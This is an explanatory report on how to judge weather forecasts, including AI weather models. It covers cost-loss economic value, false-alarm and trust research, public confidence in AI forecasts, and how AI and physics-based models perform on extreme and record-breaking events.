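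Suppose a car dealer in the Kansas forecaster's county can move his stock under cover before a hailstorm. This costs him $C$ in wages whether or not hail falls. If he leaves the cars outside and it hails, he loses $L$, which counts only the damage that moving them would have prevented. When the chance of hail is $p$, leaving them outside costs him $pL$ on average, so he should move them when

$$C < pL, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

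The fraction $C/L$ is his cost-loss ratio. If moving the cars costs 1,000 dollars and prevents a loss of 4,000 dollars, he should move them whenever the chance of hail exceeds 25 per cent. A fruit grower who spends 1,000 dollars putting up nets to prevent a loss of 2,000 dollars should do so only when the chance exceeds 50 per cent. Their thresholds differ because their cost-loss ratios differ, even if they are equally cautious.

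Relative economic value compares what a forecast saves with what a perfect forecast would save. The starting point is a user who knows only how often it hails, and who therefore protects either every day or never, whichever is cheaper. If $E$ is the total expense over the period, then

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{base rate}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{base rate}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A value of 0 means that the user would have done as well without the forecast, and a negative value means that the forecast cost them money.

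The hail model in the earlier example forecast a 10 per cent chance of hail on 80 days and a 60 per cent chance on another 20. Hail fell on 8 days in each group. The table adds a gliding club that can save 20 by paying 1 to put its gliders in a hangar.

| User | Acts above | Following the model | Knowing only the base rate | Perfect forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealer (cost 1, loss 4) | 25% | 52 | 64 (never act) | 16 | 0.25 |
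| Fruit grower (cost 1, loss 2) | 50% | 36 | 32 (never act) | 16 | −0.25 |
| Gliding club (cost 1, loss 20) | 5% | 100 | 100 (always act) | 16 | 0 |

The dealer moves his cars on the 20 days with a 60 per cent forecast, which costs 20, and loses 4 on each of the 8 hail days he misses. His total is 52, against 64 if he never acted, so he gets a quarter of the savings from a perfect forecast. The grower acts on the same days but would have done better to ignore the model. Its probabilities implied 20 days of hail, so he expected to lose 36 by following the forecasts and 40 by never using his nets. But hail fell on only 16 days, because it came on 40 per cent of the days with a 60 per cent forecast, and 40 per cent is below his threshold for acting. The gliding club acts every day with or without the model.

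The dealer therefore has good reason to rely on the model, but the grower does not. The model helps users with ratios between 0.10 and 0.40, harms those with ratios between 0.40 and 0.60, and makes no difference to the rest. Its value is highest, at about 0.36, for a user whose ratio is 0.16, the base rate of hail. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) points out that the maximum always falls at the base rate. A user with that ratio has no reason to prefer always acting to never acting, so any real information is useful.

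If the developers relabelled the 60 per cent forecasts as 40 per cent, the grower would stop using his nets and the forecasts' value to him would rise from −0.25 to 0. Better calibration would stop the model from harming him, but to help him, the model would also have to identify days on which hail was actually more likely than not.

### Whose value a published figure describes

According to *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the skill measured by the Brier score corresponds to a forecast's overall value for all potential users if their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The hail model's skill of 5 per cent is thus an average over dealers who gain, growers who lose and many people the model doesn't affect.

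Real users' cost-loss ratios are not spread evenly. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's earlier ensemble, says that ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.2 are more typical for severe weather. The choice of range can change which model looks better. In the earlier hail example, the second model gave 8 per cent on half the days and 24 per cent on the others, and had the same Brier score as the first. It is worthless to the car dealer because its forecasts never reach his 25 per cent threshold for acting. But a user with a cost of 1 and a loss of 11, who acts above 9 per cent, can use it to skip the 8 per cent days and save a little, whereas with the first model they would act every day.

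Published values also depend on who chooses the threshold. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents an AI model for extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability threshold for each user and reports the highest value. With this method the grower's value would be 0, because the best threshold in hindsight is one his forecasts never reach. The highest value shows what users could gain after learning to correct the model, but it can hide overconfidence that would hurt someone who took the forecasts literally.

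*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses the cost-loss ratio itself as the threshold, which is closer to a new user's position. It reports that models struggled to provide value for rain and wind when the ratio was below 0.01. Ensemble size is one likely reason. With 31 members, the smallest nonzero probability a simple count can give is about 3 per cent, so a user who should act at 1 per cent has to act whenever even one member predicts a storm.

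Even so, an ensemble is useful to many more people than a single forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* measured the value of forecasts for weather in the highest or lowest 10% of local values. A day ahead, the single forecast had value only for cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from about 0.01 to 0.89. At weather stations, both had little value for wind, and only in the first few days.

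Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether forecasts with similar scores lead to similar costs. They compared the AI ensemble ArchesWeatherGen with the physics-based IFS ensemble on simulated decisions in Europe in 2021. Fifteen days ahead, the two ensembles had nearly the same CRPS for temperature. But in decisions about protecting crops from frost, using the AI ensemble instead of IFS cut costs by up to 15 per cent for hardy crops, which only severe frost damages, and raised them by up to 11 per cent for sensitive ones. For heat protection ten days ahead, the AI ensemble cut costs by up to 9 per cent when the danger threshold was high. For wind farms deciding how much power to promise, costs hardly differed between the two ensembles.

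These results show that the ranking can change with the user, but a farmer could not use them to choose a model. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for weather decisions, so they made up plausible ones. They also judged each ensemble against a different estimate of the true weather, on a grid too coarse to show a frost hollow.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs the loss and the cost in the same units, which is a serious problem when the loss is a life. If closing a fairground for an evening costs 20,000 dollars, and officials value the deaths and injuries from a direct hit at 20 million dollars, they should close it whenever the chance of a hit exceeds 0.1 per cent. That could be most evenings in a stormy spring, and nobody can tell 0.1 per cent from 0.5 by counting the members of a 50-member ensemble. Doubling the value placed on those deaths and injuries would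 halve the threshold, so the answer depends heavily on an ethical judgement that no forecast can supply. The rule also combines costs and losses that fall on different people, since the fairground's owner pays for closing while the visitors bear the risk of it staying open.

One alternative is to score forecasts of the conditions that cause harm. McGovern and colleagues do this in their test cases for severe weather. For heat waves, they check the forecast of the daily minimum temperature as well as the maximum, because more people can die when the nights are too warm for them to cool down. A health service can use these scores to choose which model to consult, but it still has to decide when to warn.

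In this model, even a perfect forecast has no value to users who cannot act on it. Others can act only at a cost that outsiders overlook. PreventionWeb's *USA: How disaster warnings can get your attention* describes interviews by Kim Klockow McClain, a NOAA scientist, with disaster survivors in Lee County, Alabama. Some who stayed put had good plans to go to a relative or friend in a more solid house, but going there and waiting could take all day, and "people were losing money". A forecaster might think they distrusted the warning, when they may have believed it but been unable to afford another lost day.

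A public warning also reaches people with different ratios. If an office warned on all 20 of the 60 per cent days, the dealer would save 12 and the grower would lose 4. The warnings would reduce their combined expense, but they would increase the total if there were more than three growers for each dealer. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, summarizes Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith's argument that a yes-or-no forecast depends on a hidden assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate. When a forecast gives a probability instead, each user can decide how many to tolerate.

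People do not always follow the rule, even when they know the probability. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), LeClerc suggests that some people ignore warnings because they tend to gamble when choosing between a certain cost and a possible loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this tendency with an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options as lives saved, 72 per cent of participants preferred to save 200 people for certain, but 78 per cent preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die when the same options were described as deaths.

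Finally, the rule treats each day separately. If a false alarm today makes people ignore next week's warning, the harm goes beyond the wasted protection.

### False alarms and misses

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms, could be important. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested it in a controlled experiment, which LeClerc's dissertation describes in detail. Students played managers who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost 1,000 dollars of play money, and failing to salt before a frost cost 5,000, so the best policy was to salt when the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent. A computer aid gave advice, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied the probability of frost at which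 it recommended salting. The analysis included 354 participants, some of them in a control group that received no advice.

| Aid advised salting at | False alarm ratio | Frosts missed (of 18) | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares participants' choices with those of the control group, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference. Trust rose by a total of 0.43 points as false alarms fell, a little under half a standard deviation. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

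Participants who received advice based on the 40 per cent threshold gave the highest trust ratings, yet the advice had no overall effect on their decisions. LeClerc suggests that the misses may have put them off. They had good reason to be wary, since following the advice exactly would have cost an expected 1,138 dollars a night, compared with 920 dollars for the advice at 20 per cent. An office that chose its warning threshold based on trust ratings could have picked the worst of the four.

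Nobody in the experiment could be hurt, and most participants were about 19 years old. Surveys of people who live with tornadoes are closer to the real problem, but their results disagree. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) surveyed residents of one US region and matched their answers to the National Weather Service's records of warnings and tornadoes. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. The local record, people's knowledge and their demographic characteristics each explained part of how accurate they thought the system was. This supports the idea that errors reduce trust and that lower trust makes people less likely to respond, though the evidence on response is only what people said they would do.

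For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had actually done. In their statistical model, a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher in a person's county was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39 per cent lower odds of sheltering as opposed to doing nothing.

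Yet the county's ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and that belief did not predict what they did. On a scale of 1 to 10, about 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2, although most areas had a ratio above one half. If people don't notice the false alarms, the alarms seem unlikely to change their behaviour, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible. Only 11 per cent of the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

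Lim and colleagues, however, found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, based on four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. The sample deliberately included many residents of mobile homes, who are at greater risk in a tornado. But ratios in these counties averaged almost 0.9, and about 30 per cent of participants lived where every recent warning had been a false alarm, so there were few participants from counties with low ratios for comparison.

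Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. False alarms may not have caused these increases, because the casualty records do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

The studies make a modest cry-wolf effect plausible but do not establish its size outside the laboratory. They give a weather service little reason to accept many more misses to reduce false alarms. In the salting experiment, when participants were not shown probabilities, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent tripled the missed frosts and made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

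### Telling people the probability

LeClerc and Joslyn also gave some participants the chance of frost along with the advice. This worked better than cutting false alarms. Among participants whose aid used the correct 20 per cent threshold, compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20, and the expected cost of their decisions fell from about 1,050 to 991 dollars a night. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but this increase was only marginally significant.

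One explanation is that people forgive a false alarm more easily when the forecast gave a probability. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of frost and none comes, the forecast has not been shown to be wrong. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment based on a cost-loss game, supports this. More people protected themselves when given probabilities than when given flat recommendations, because the recommendations' false certainty made people more likely to disregard them after false alarms (the cry-wolf effect). Forecasts that combined the two had most of the benefits of each. A follow-up found little evidence that explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation could replace giving the figures.

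How a warning displays probability also matters. Tornado warnings in the United States show the area at risk as an outline on a map, although a tornado is more likely in some parts of it than in others. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments comparing the plain outline with five versions that included probabilities. The probabilities improved people's understanding and raised their trust, but colour-coding led to several misunderstandings.

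These benefits depend on the probabilities being roughly right. In the salting experiment, the average stated chance of frost was 29 per cent, and frost occurred on 30 per cent of nights. If an overconfident model supplied the probabilities, a public that had learned to act on them would be in the fruit grower's position.

### Forecasts labelled as AI

In 2026 the Met Office asked more than 6,000 UK adults about existing physics-based weather forecasts and possible future AI ones. Its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that about 80 per cent would be confident using physics-based forecasts to make decisions about both everyday and important events, compared with about 40 per cent for AI forecasts. Around 78 per cent thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45 per cent for AI. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still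 won't trust an AI weather* adds that 11 per cent were "very confident" in AI forecasts and 30 per cent in traditional ones.

Much of the gap may come from lack of knowledge. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of respondents said they did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1 per cent said this of physics-based ones. Edward Pope, who led the research, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism" because people have had decades of experience with physics-based forecasts and almost none with AI ones. Bitterman's *Preliminary analysis of AI quesions from WW25* reports that, in comments on a survey about using AI for weather tasks, about 30 opponents wrote that they did not trust AI, while about 50 people with mixed views wrote that they did not know enough about it.

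American polls with different questions have found less hostility. In YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a survey of 1,100 US adults, 28 per cent thought human meteorologists more reliable than algorithms, 5 per cent thought the reverse, and 45 per cent considered them equally accurate. Cool Your Bytes' *The Great Trust Deficit* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 74 per cent of Americans want AI to play at least a small role in weather forecasting. People can hold this view and still have the doubts found in the British survey, since a small role for AI leaves a forecaster in charge.

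All these surveys record opinions about AI forecasting in general, and none shows what people would do if a hail warning on their phone carried an AI label. The nearest causal evidence comes from outside meteorology. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 3,861 people, in which the label made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. A warning differs from most online content because people usually know who sent it. In the YouGov survey, 69 per cent rated the National Weather Service trustworthy or very trustworthy. Of the people surveyed in the area of the Met Office's red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96 per cent knew of the warning, and 97 per cent of those said they had acted. An experiment that sent the same warning from the same service with and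 without an AI label could show how much of that response would remain with the label.

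## Testing models on rare and record-breaking events

A model can have the best average score of any in use and still fail in the one storm that kills people.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a hurricane model gets through a season of 13 storms without a large miss. If the storms are independent and the model's true rate of large misses is $p$, the chance of such a season is $(1-p)^{13}$. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

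$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the clean season therefore rules out only miss rates above about 21 per cent. A model that badly misforecasts one storm in five could still have a clean season.

A forecaster would need 59 storms without a large miss to lower the limit to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent. At 13 storms a year, 299 storms would take 23 years, and the model would have to stay unchanged throughout.

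Even these figures are optimistic, because storms in one season share the same warm water and steering winds, so 13 of them may carry less information than 13 independent cases. The calculation also treats all storms alike. If only two of the 13 were very strong, the limit for very strong storms is 78 per cent.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring models only on past disasters rewards forecasts that predict disaster too often. The hail model from the earlier example gave a 10 per cent chance of hail on 8 of the 16 hail days and 60 per cent on the other 8. Its Brier score on those 16 days is 0.485. A forecaster who predicted hail with certainty every day would get a perfect 0 on the same days. Over all 100 days, she would score 0.84, far worse than the model's 0.128.

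Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. It can also make a sound model look bad. Suppose 10 days in 100 reach 42°C and the others reach 38°C. A physics-based model forecasts 42°C on ten days and is right on five of them. An AI model has the same information, but because it was trained on squared error, it forecasts the average outcome, which is 40°C on those ten days and 38.2°C on the rest.

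| Mean squared error | Physics-based model | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 hottest days | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| All 100 days | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The AI model is more accurate overall but less accurate on the hot days, even though the two models' forecasts contain the same amount of information. A forecaster who issues warnings at 41°C would still prefer the physics-based model, unless she had learned that when the AI model forecasts 40°C, there is a 50% chance of 42°C.

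One way out is to test models on ordinary days too. Another is a score that covers every day but counts only the part of the forecast above a threshold $t$. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by starting the integral in the CRPS at $t$:

$$\text{twCRPS}_t = \int_t^{\infty}\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

If the day stays below the threshold, any probability that the forecast put above it still costs something, so constant alarms no longer pay.

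### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can make an event unprecedented for a model by removing all similar events from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using FourCastNet, an early global AI weather model. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

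Sun and colleagues prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three classes of hurricane. This removed a quarter of the data, so the third set left out a random quarter but kept the strong cyclones. The last two sets each left out strong cyclones in one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Sun and colleagues trained five models on each set and tested all 25 on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, about Category 5 in ERA5.

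The models trained on the complete data forecast the deepening of these storms fairly well, though their storms were somewhat too weak. Removing a random quarter of the data made little difference. When the models were trained without strong cyclones, their forecasts barely fell below 980 hPa, and they forecast that a storm already stronger than any in their training data would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. These models forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign in the output that anything was wrong.

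Yet these models did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones. A weather service that checked only those scores would have had no reason to distrust the models, even though a good average record did not justify trusting them on strong cyclones.

Models that had seen strong cyclones only in other basins forecast them much better than models trained without any strong cyclones, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms they matched models trained on the complete data. Deep lows outside the tropics did not help, although the training data contained many with equally low pressure. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. It may therefore matter less whether an event is new to a region than whether the training data include an event from any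 region that works the same way.

Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, because each model took about a week to train on four graphics processors. They expect the result to hold for other AI models that learn in the same way, but this is a conjecture.

Newer models still underestimate the intensity of strong cyclones, even with such storms in their training data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 2025, they compared FGN and the operational version of GenCast with the physics-based IFS ensemble. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the IFS did. Both AI ensembles underestimated peak winds, while the IFS stayed within 10 per cent of ECMWF's analysis on average.

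Part of the weakness may come from ERA5, which understates cyclone winds and supplied most of the training data. Google DeepMind trained both models further on ECMWF's operational analyses, but the storms they forecast still resembled those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues tested only cyclones that occurred, so their scores cannot measure how often each model predicts a cyclone that never forms.

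### Record heat, cold and wind

Records offer a larger sample of events beyond the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted a record whenever the temperature or wind in a grid cell went beyond anything in ERA5 for that cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land in 2020. These records provide less evidence than the same number of independent events would, because one heat wave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

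One study compared three AI models that make single forecasts, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's IFS. Over the whole test year, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time, especially the shortest. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if the forecasts were capped near that record. The results were similar for 2018, and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ECMWF's operational analyses.

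Choosing cases by what happened invites the forecaster's dilemma, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also counted false alarms, and HRES still performed better. They then compared HRES with the operational GraphCast only on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES again performed better, but this check leaves out the records that worry forecasters most, which are those that either model failed to forecast.

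Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) scored the same AI models for the same year in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* and reached nearly the opposite result. They turned each forecast into a set of probabilities, based on the outcomes that had followed higher and lower forecasts from the same model at the same place. For instance, if 42°C often follows a forecast of 39°C, the new forecast gives 42°C a substantial chance. They then scored these probabilities with the threshold-weighted CRPS. For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and forecast range.

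The two results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models' forecasts serve a forecaster who takes them literally, while Biegert and colleagues measured how well they could serve one who knew how to correct them. Biegert and colleagues' result is a best case because the corrections came from the same year as the test. In a trial with corrections from earlier years, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly held for the most extreme 1 per cent of cases, but the corrections generally lost more of their benefit at more extreme thresholds. A forecaster facing a record has few earlier records to base a correction on, so the test of uncorrected forecasts is probably her safer guide to these models.

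Ensembles avoid much of this dispute because they produce probabilities directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared the operational versions of GenCast and FGN with the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, FGN's Brier score was 24 per cent better than that of the IFS, and GenCast's was 21 per cent better. Statistically correcting the IFS for its past errors improved its score by only 14 per cent.

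The AI ensembles also left fewer records outside their range. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 per cent of records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for FGN and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every IFS forecast made 12 and 36 hours earlier, while GenCast gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

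These figures use ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and the results for records depend heavily on that choice. That analysis contains 795,818 record cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but they share only 317,268. With ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, at a time when it was night over most land. The AI ensembles did better again when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were still hotter than every AI member, and over 60 per cent were hotter than every IFS member. Anyone who plans for the hottest member of any of these ensembles will therefore often be underprepared for record heat.

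For record heat, this is good evidence that the newer AI ensembles deserve at least as much trust as the physics-based ensemble of 2022. But it covers only one year, and ECMWF has since refined its ensemble's grid. It also doesn't settle the question for wind or rain, which vary more from place to place than temperature. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data. Zhang and colleagues expect AI ensembles to have similar trouble with unprecedented events because the ensembles learn from the same history. Their team is now testing recent AI ensembles, according to Physics World.

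### Extreme Weather Bench

Statistics on grid cells do not show whether a model correctly predicted where a cyclone would make landfall or how warm the nights would be during a heat wave. Extreme Weather Bench, which McGovern and colleagues released in May 2026, tests models on specific events from 2020 to 2024. It covers heat waves, major freezes, days with severe thunderstorm outbreaks, tropical cyclones, and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring floods. Where possible, it compares forecasts with station measurements, storm reports and observed cyclone tracks instead of ERA5.

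The 98 cyclones vary in strength, and all made landfall. A model with no large miss in 98 independent storms could still have a miss rate as high as 3 per cent, though this is a much tighter limit than one season of storms can give. The limit is looser for a single coast or category because it includes fewer storms.

To counter the forecaster's dilemma, the set includes what McGovern and colleagues call marginal events. For temperature, these are periods of at least five days when a large region stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of its usual range. For thunderstorms in North America, they are days with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports. Completely quiet days would have been too easy to forecast, and the United States has almost none from March to September.

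McGovern and colleagues compared the single-forecast AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, and the results were mixed:

| Events | AI models compared with HRES |
|---|---|
| 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, daily high | Only AIFS was better at all forecast ranges |
| 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, daily low | None was better |
| Marginal temperature days | All were better |
| Major freezes | All had trouble with the lowest temperatures at longer ranges |
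| Severe thunderstorm outbreaks | Mostly better at outlining the area at risk |
| Marginal thunderstorm days | Tended to forecast too much risk |
| Atmospheric rivers | Better in almost all cases at outlining the moist area |
| Cyclone landfalls, Western Hemisphere | Mostly better on central pressure, but worse at longer ranges |
| Cyclone landfalls, Eastern Hemisphere | All were worse on wind speed |

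The heat wave shows why the choice of measure matters. Many homes in the area have no air conditioning, so the overnight lows mattered as well as the daily highs. A health service that chose AIFS based on its forecasts of the highs would have had worse forecasts of the lows than HRES provided.

AIFS's success also calls for caution. McGovern and colleagues chose 2020 to 2024 because developers often keep those years out of training, but they note that some recent models train on all of ERA5. If they tested the operational version of AIFS, which was trained on data up to 2022, its training data included the heat wave.

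Training may still explain part of the difference between models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* measured how strongly forecasts fall short as temperatures become more extreme. AIFS had a near-zero shortfall for the same heat wave, which the paper attributes partly to further training on operational analyses. Across the models tested, the coefficient for this shortfall in five-day forecasts was at most about 0.28 for heat but 0.34 to 0.56 for cold. Cold outbreaks involve sharper temperature contrasts, and the training data contain fewer good examples of them. A forecaster who trusts an AI model in heat waves should not assume it will do as well in a freeze.

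The AI models' grids are too coarse for single storms, so the thunderstorm test looks for unstable air combined with winds that change strongly with height. The models did well on outbreak days but signalled too much risk on marginal days, which a list of disasters would have left out. Some of their success may therefore come from signalling risk too readily. McGovern and colleagues plan to add ensembles, which the first release does not cover.

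### Snow on the Gulf Coast

The best-known counterexample to the doubts about extrapolation is AIFS's forecast of the winter storm of 20 to 22 January 2025. The storm brought blizzard conditions to the US Gulf Coast and broke snowfall records at several stations. Moldovan and colleagues found no clear precedent for it in ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analyses, yet AIFS forecast the snow 10 days ahead, earlier than the physics-based IFS. By four days ahead, both models forecast it correctly.

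This shows that an AI model can forecast an event well outside its training data, so the failure in the cyclone experiment does not apply to all such events. The model may have succeeded because its training data contain many snowstorms farther north, which made the weather conditions familiar even though the location was not. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in the 2024 Dubai floods well, perhaps because the weather resembled past extremes in other regions. If so, both cases fit the finding that FourCastNet could learn about strong cyclones in one ocean from those in another.

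The snowstorm is weak evidence of how often AIFS succeeds. By the calculation used for the 13 storms, one success out of one rules out only miss rates above 95 per cent. The developers also chose the case after the event, and they do not report how often AIFS has wrongly forecast such snow ten days ahead. An emergency manager on the Gulf Coast would need that record before requesting snowploughs so early. The developers also compared the forecasts with a short-range IFS forecast rather than with measured snow depths.

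### Tests of physical consistency

An unprecedented storm has no past case for comparison, but the wind, pressure and temperature in a forecast of it should still be physically consistent with each other. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) is a framework that checks several relationships between such variables.

The simplest is hydrostatic balance, in which the upward push of pressure supports the weight of the air. Warm air takes up more room, so the thickness of a layer between two pressure levels depends on its average temperature $\bar T$:

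$$\Delta Z = \frac{R\,\bar T}{g}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Here $R$ is the gas constant for air and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Between 850 and 500 hPa, each degree of warming should thicken the layer by about 15.5 metres. If the layer warms by 4 degrees in a forecast, it should thicken by 62 metres. A forecast in which it thickened by only 10 metres would be physically inconsistent.

Outside the tropics, the force from pressure differences roughly cancels the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation. This geostrophic balance links pressure to wind, so a deep low should have strong winds circling it. The real atmosphere is never exactly in balance, so the framework measures how much more imbalance a forecast has than the reference data.

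AI models do fairly well on these tests at the ranges that matter for warnings. Over the first ten days, single-forecast AI models are at least as close to hydrostatic balance in that layer as ERA5, according to *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026). Imbalance developed in much longer runs, which matter for climate research. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) found that GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather are about as close to geostrophic balance as ERA5. At first ArchesWeather looked much better balanced, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed ERA5 to the same level of detail, which shows that blurring can help a forecast pass such a test.

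Strong cyclones are a harder test. The air in them moves in tight circles, so the balance must also include the centrifugal force:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

The left side is the pull towards the centre, given by the slope of a pressure surface at distance $r$. On the right, $V$ is the wind speed and $f$ measures the Coriolis effect. Sun and colleagues found that ERA5's Category 5 storms satisfy this equation but FourCastNet's do not within about 200 km of the centre. The models trained on complete data forecast the storms far better than those trained without strong cyclones, but were no more consistent with the equation, so a forecaster could not have used this test to choose between them.

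A forecast storm can also have consistent wind and pressure but still be too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues compared the strongest wind with the lowest pressure in each forecast storm. The rank correlation, which is −1 when ordering storms from strongest to weakest wind also orders them from lowest to highest pressure, was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. The AI storms had the right relationship between wind and pressure, but their winds were too light and their central pressures too high. A forecaster deciding on an evacuation could not tell from this consistency that the forecast winds were too low.

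Researchers have also begun to apply these tests to finer grids. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) tested whether MET Norway's Bris model maintained the balances above in a storm, and whether the air flowing into a region matched the air flowing out. It focused on the middle and upper atmosphere, where mountains disturb the balances less. According to the paper, these checks do not fully test physical consistency.

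## How forecasters judge new guidance

A forecaster who meets a new tool has usually run none of these tests herself, so she relies on what the developers tell her and, later, on her own experience of its forecasts. Cains and colleagues studied how 16 National Weather Service forecasters formed a first opinion of one of two AI prototypes, the random forest that predicts severe hail or the neural network that classifies simulated storms. The study measured perceived trustworthiness, so its results show what persuades forecasters, which may not be what makes a tool good.

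### How the interviews worked

The interviews took place online between October 2021 and May 2022 and typically lasted 90 minutes. The forecasters each came from a different office and had a median of 16 years in the service. Seven reviewed the hail tool and nine reviewed the storm classifier. The scientists who built the tools did not collect or analyse the data, which reduced the risk of interpreting the answers too favourably.

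Before the interview, each forecaster recalled a recent severe weather event that had been hard to forecast. With that event in mind, they rated 20 features of guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning about a new tool and once for using it on shift. The interviewers later asked which guidance the forecaster had used during the same event and why, since people describe their habits more accurately when they have a particular day to think about.

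The main part began with one slide with some background on the tool and a sample of its output. The forecaster rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). The forecaster then saw six virtual sticky notes, each linked to information about one aspect of the tool. They read the information, said aloud whatever came to mind, and sorted each note by whether it raised trustworthiness, lowered it or made no difference. Then they rated the tool again.

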